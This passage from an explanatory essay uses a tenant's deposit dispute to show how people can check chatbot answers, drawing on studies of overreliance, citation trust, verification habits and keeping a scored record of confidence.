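Reading both sides also made people defer less: on average, they multiplied their odds in favour of the model's answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for the others. The model was right three times in four, so its answer alone had a likelihood ratio of 3. But people who read both sides had Brier scores about 14% worse, probably because some of them came to doubt correct answers. So asking for the landlord's side can protect the tenant when her chatbot is wrong, but it can also reduce her justified confidence when the chatbot is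 right.

The conversations also suggest that comparing a model's answers can help people find its mistakes. In 72 of them, people reached the right answer even though the model had been wrong when asked directly. In 20 of those, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed that it contradicted itself, combined its answers to different questions, or did both. If the tenant gets a different rule in her second conversation than in her first, she has learned not to rely on either until she has looked the rule up. If she gets the same rule both times, she has learned less, because a model can repeat a mistake.

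### Looking up the claim the answer depends on

Suppose the scratches by the door, hardly mentioned in the first conversation, come up in the fresh one. The tenant now knows to look up whether the rule on ordinary wear covers eight-year-old paint and what it says about scratches. She reads the official text, including the exceptions. If she is wrong about the law, reading it should reveal the mistake. Confirming that tribunals hear deposit disputes would not test her view, because they hear them whether or not she is right.

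People often don't choose so carefully. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened to the freelancers who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

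The freelancers ended up right 73% to 74% of the time, no better than if they had copied GPT-4. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, but it didn't help. Experts thought only about 40% of the listed questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

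The researchers suspect that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. To guard against this, the tenant can decide before she searches what she would expect to find if the chatbot were wrong, such as an exception for scratches or a shorter lifetime for paint.

Links in chatbot answers make checking easier, but they can also lead people to trust an answer without opening them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that, with every one, users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. Rates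 were highest with ChatGPT, where users hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%.

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), the 20 students interviewed also took links as a sign of accuracy, usually without opening them. One had asked Microsoft's Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. She first judged a cited page reliable because it came from a health service. When she looked more closely, she saw that it was about Sage and Thyme, a course that teaches people how to talk to someone in distress. The page made her wonder, but she still thought the answer was right because it sounded logical.

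People check much more when the evidence is right in front of them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, its certainty, and two documents they could open in the same window. Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research, and they used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

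The experiment mainly tested explanations. People who saw reasons why the system was certain or uncertain used its wrong verdicts 32% of the time, compared with 39% for people who saw reasons for the verdict and 36% for people who saw no reasons. These differences could be due to chance. Matching the wording of answers to a model's internal confidence had helped readers in earlier research, but these explanations were more complicated. They listed phrases in the documents that agreed or conflicted with the claim, and one participant called some of them "very contradictory and confused".

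An explanation can also discourage checking. Among people who saw no reasons, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. *AI Watchdog* reviews five earlier studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem. Checking a chatbot's quotation from the deposit rule against the official text is usually easier than working out the law from scratch. But the system Warren and colleagues tested gave a single verdict and didn't hold a conversation. The researchers also told people to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, whereas the tenant has to judge her sources herself.

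The tenant's source also needs to be independent of the chatbot. The students Seymour and colleagues interviewed often planned to check Copilot's answers with a search engine, even though they believed Copilot got its answers from one. If the chatbot took its rule from a website that misquotes the law, a search may lead her back to the same website.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured what people gained from checking a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six factual questions with answers from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, half of them wrong, and used a browser extension to record which pages people visited. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't predict more correct answers. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which online sources are misleading. For example, dolphins were the first non-primates shown to recognise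 themselves in a mirror, in 2001, but many websites credit elephants, whose better-known test came in 2006.

People who tended to consult a second AI were more accurate overall. But each person did no better on the questions where they consulted it more, so the difference may come from the kind of people who consult a second AI. When the first chatbot was wrong, the link between using a second AI and accuracy was weaker and could be due to chance. A second chatbot can help find the official rule, but its agreement with the first isn't a substitute for reading the rule.

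Checking seemed to be mostly a matter of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether they checked it. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sources. Those who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it, so the tenant shouldn't skip the rule just because she has rented for years.

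Habits like these may be teachable. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students who had taken a workshop on AI used the ready-made prompts they were offered about 15 percentage points less often. They also judged the AI's answers more accurately, mainly when the prompt was specific.

### Keeping score

The other checks test this answer, while a scored record measures how often the tenant is right after talking to a chatbot, which is what matters on the results view. For each question, she writes down the date, the chatbot, her confidence before and after the conversation, and later whether the claim was true. The entry for the deposit might read "60% before, 90% after the chat, 80% after reading the rule".

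A user who records her confidence in each claim before and after a chat can check whether the chats are helping. Raising her confidence in a group of claims improves her Brier score only if the share that turn out true is closer to the new number than to the old one. If she goes from 60% to 90%, that share must be above the midpoint, 75%. If only 70% of the claims turn out true, she would have scored better by staying at 60%.

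A short record can reflect bad luck as well as good. Someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting three or more of ten claims wrong, but only about a 1% chance of getting six or more of 20 wrong. If she gets six or more of 20 wrong, she should start lowering the confidence she states.

The support for this check is mainly argument. The best experimental evidence is that people followed an unreliable AI much less when they learned after each conversation whether it had been right. The renter's own record would take longer to build, since most renters have few disputes in a lifetime. She can speed it up with smaller questions that official guidance answers clearly, such as how long a landlord has to return a deposit. Those questions may be easier than her dispute, though, so a good score on them doesn't show that 90% is the right level of confidence in the paint dispute.

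She also has to decide which questions to score before she knows the answers, and record the ones she got wrong as carefully as the ones she got right. Looking up only the claims that seem doubtful will make the chatbot look worse than it is, and noting only the disputes she wins will make it look better. The record can go out of date when the developer replaces the model behind the chatbot, so she should note the version and give less weight to results from an older one.
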